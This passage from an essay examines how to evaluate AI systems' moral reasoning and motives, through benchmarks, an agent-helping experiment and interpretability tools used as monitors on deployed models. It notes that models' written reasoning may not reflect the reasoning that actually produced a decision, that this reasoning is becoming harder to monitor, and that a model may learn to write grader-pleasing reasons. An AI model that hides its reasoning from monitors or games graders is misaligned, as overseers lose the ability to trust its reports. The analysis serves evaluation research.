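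An experiment by Kilov and others suggests that this can inflate scores. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that language models mostly did better than people without expertise on standard cases, but several did significantly worse than people when the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant details. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a more recent essay, argues that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and invites readers to check by asking a leading model about their own dilemmas. The essay may well be right, but someone who describes a dilemma has already decided which facts to include, so this check has the same weakness that Kilov's experiment exposed.

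Grading a model's written reasoning is of limited help. *MOREBENCH* (2025) evaluates how models reach moral decisions as well as what they decide, using 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria written by experts. MINT Research reports that models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. The benchmark is a useful measure of written reasoning, but that may not be the reasoning that produced the decision, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed. Snoswell and colleagues also point out that models understand morality far better than they behave, so even sound moral advice is weak evidence of how a model will act.

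Evaluators can also test for reasons by making good behaviour harder or less rewarding. *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, the 2023 study, starts with the example of someone who volunteers for a charity to impress a date. If the date leaves or the shifts get longer, this volunteer will probably quit sooner than one who cares about the charity. The researchers looked for a similar difference in three small AI agents.

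Each agent lived in a simulated world with a shorter partner. The tall agent could eat any fruit and reach all of it. The short one could digest only yellow fruit and could not reach the trees, so it often needed the tall one to pick a fruit and drop it. The researchers placed a desert between the yellow fruit and the red, and made helping more costly by widening it. They trained the tall agents with the reward

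r′ = r − β max(T − S, 0),

where r is the reward from eating, and T and S are running totals of what the tall and short agents have recently earned. The agent thus loses reward when it gets ahead of its partner, and β sets how much. With β at 0.75, the tall agent kept helping most as the desert widened. With β at 0.5 it helped less, and with β at 0.25 it stopped helping once there was a cost.

The researchers draw no conclusion about the agents' morality because they lacked a control. An agent that keeps helping to its own disadvantage may simply be bad at adjusting to disadvantages of any kind. To rule this out, they would have to show that the same agent gives up a morally neutral activity when it becomes disadvantageous. They doubt that their agents would pass this test, and think the tall agents would probably behave the same even if the short one were gone.

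Even with that control, the test would have limits. The formula penalises the gap between the agents, which the tall agent could also narrow by eating less, so its training didn't specifically reward concern for its partner. Making help more demanding is also a better test of how strong a motive is than of what kind it is, since Kant's shopkeeper might go to great trouble to keep a profitable customer. Removing the suspected benefit, as when the date goes home, tests more directly whether someone was acting for it.

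### How usable internal evidence is now

Interpretability researchers now put less emphasis on explaining models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks but now prioritises work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

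One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning should therefore recheck, for each more capable model, how much that reasoning reveals.

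The most practical new tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how one of them works:

1. A copy of the model receives a list of activations and writes a description of them.
2. Another copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations.
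3. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original.

A description that leaves out important information should make the reconstruction worse. But training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and some are partly false. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a king the text never mentions. The descriptions' general themes are more trustworthy than their details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

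The tool has already helped researchers explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Anyone with access to the training data could confirm this finding without trusting the tool.

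Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify something the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

According to Lindsey, such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on deployed models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This fits the evidence, since the tools are currently more useful for finding what to investigate than for certifying that a system is safe. A result that shows no problem should not replace a realistic test when one is possible.

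In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that the field gave up on studying them directly because it misread early evidence. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but if it is correct, internal checks could become much more informative, which would change their value on the predictor view. The intrinsic view needs more, because knowing what each neuron responds to would not settle whether an assistant cares about its patients.

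### Systems that are safe but unfamiliar

None of the three views requires every system to work as its designers intended. On the predictor view, an unfamiliar mechanism matters only if it leaves people less sure what the system will do, and tests can remove that uncertainty. The grounds for the intrinsic view don't favour a mechanism just because its designers intended it. One objection to evaluating mechanisms is that people will reject good systems for working in unexpected ways, and this is a good objection to a rule that did require the intended mechanism. Doctors might turn down an assistant that relies on a real sign of illness they had overlooked, and patients would be worse off.

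The better tests don't require a human-like mechanism either. The researchers who measured helping that involves a sacrifice designed their method to apply to both people and machines, however their behaviour arose. Snoswell and colleagues propose that a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike and makes reasonable mistakes. A system could meet all four conditions through a mechanism nobody had foreseen.

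The last condition still favours familiar systems to some extent, because people find it easier to call a mistake reasonable if they might have made it themselves. Snoswell and colleagues include it because people can anticipate reasonable mistakes and take precautions. An image classifier that confuses two breeds of cat is easier to work with than one that makes fewer mistakes but occasionally takes a cat for a bus. Unfamiliar systems may therefore need more testing before anyone relies on them. This burden on their developers is fair if the extra tests address a specific uncertainty and the system can pass them.

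Demanding familiar reasons could also make the facsimile problem worse. Snoswell and colleagues hope developers will use good evaluations of moral reasoning to train models as well as test them. That might improve the models' conduct, but a model rewarded for reasons its graders recognise may just learn to write such reasons. Evaluators should therefore keep some tests out of training, and judge an assistant's explanations by whether its advice changes when the facts cited in those explanations change.
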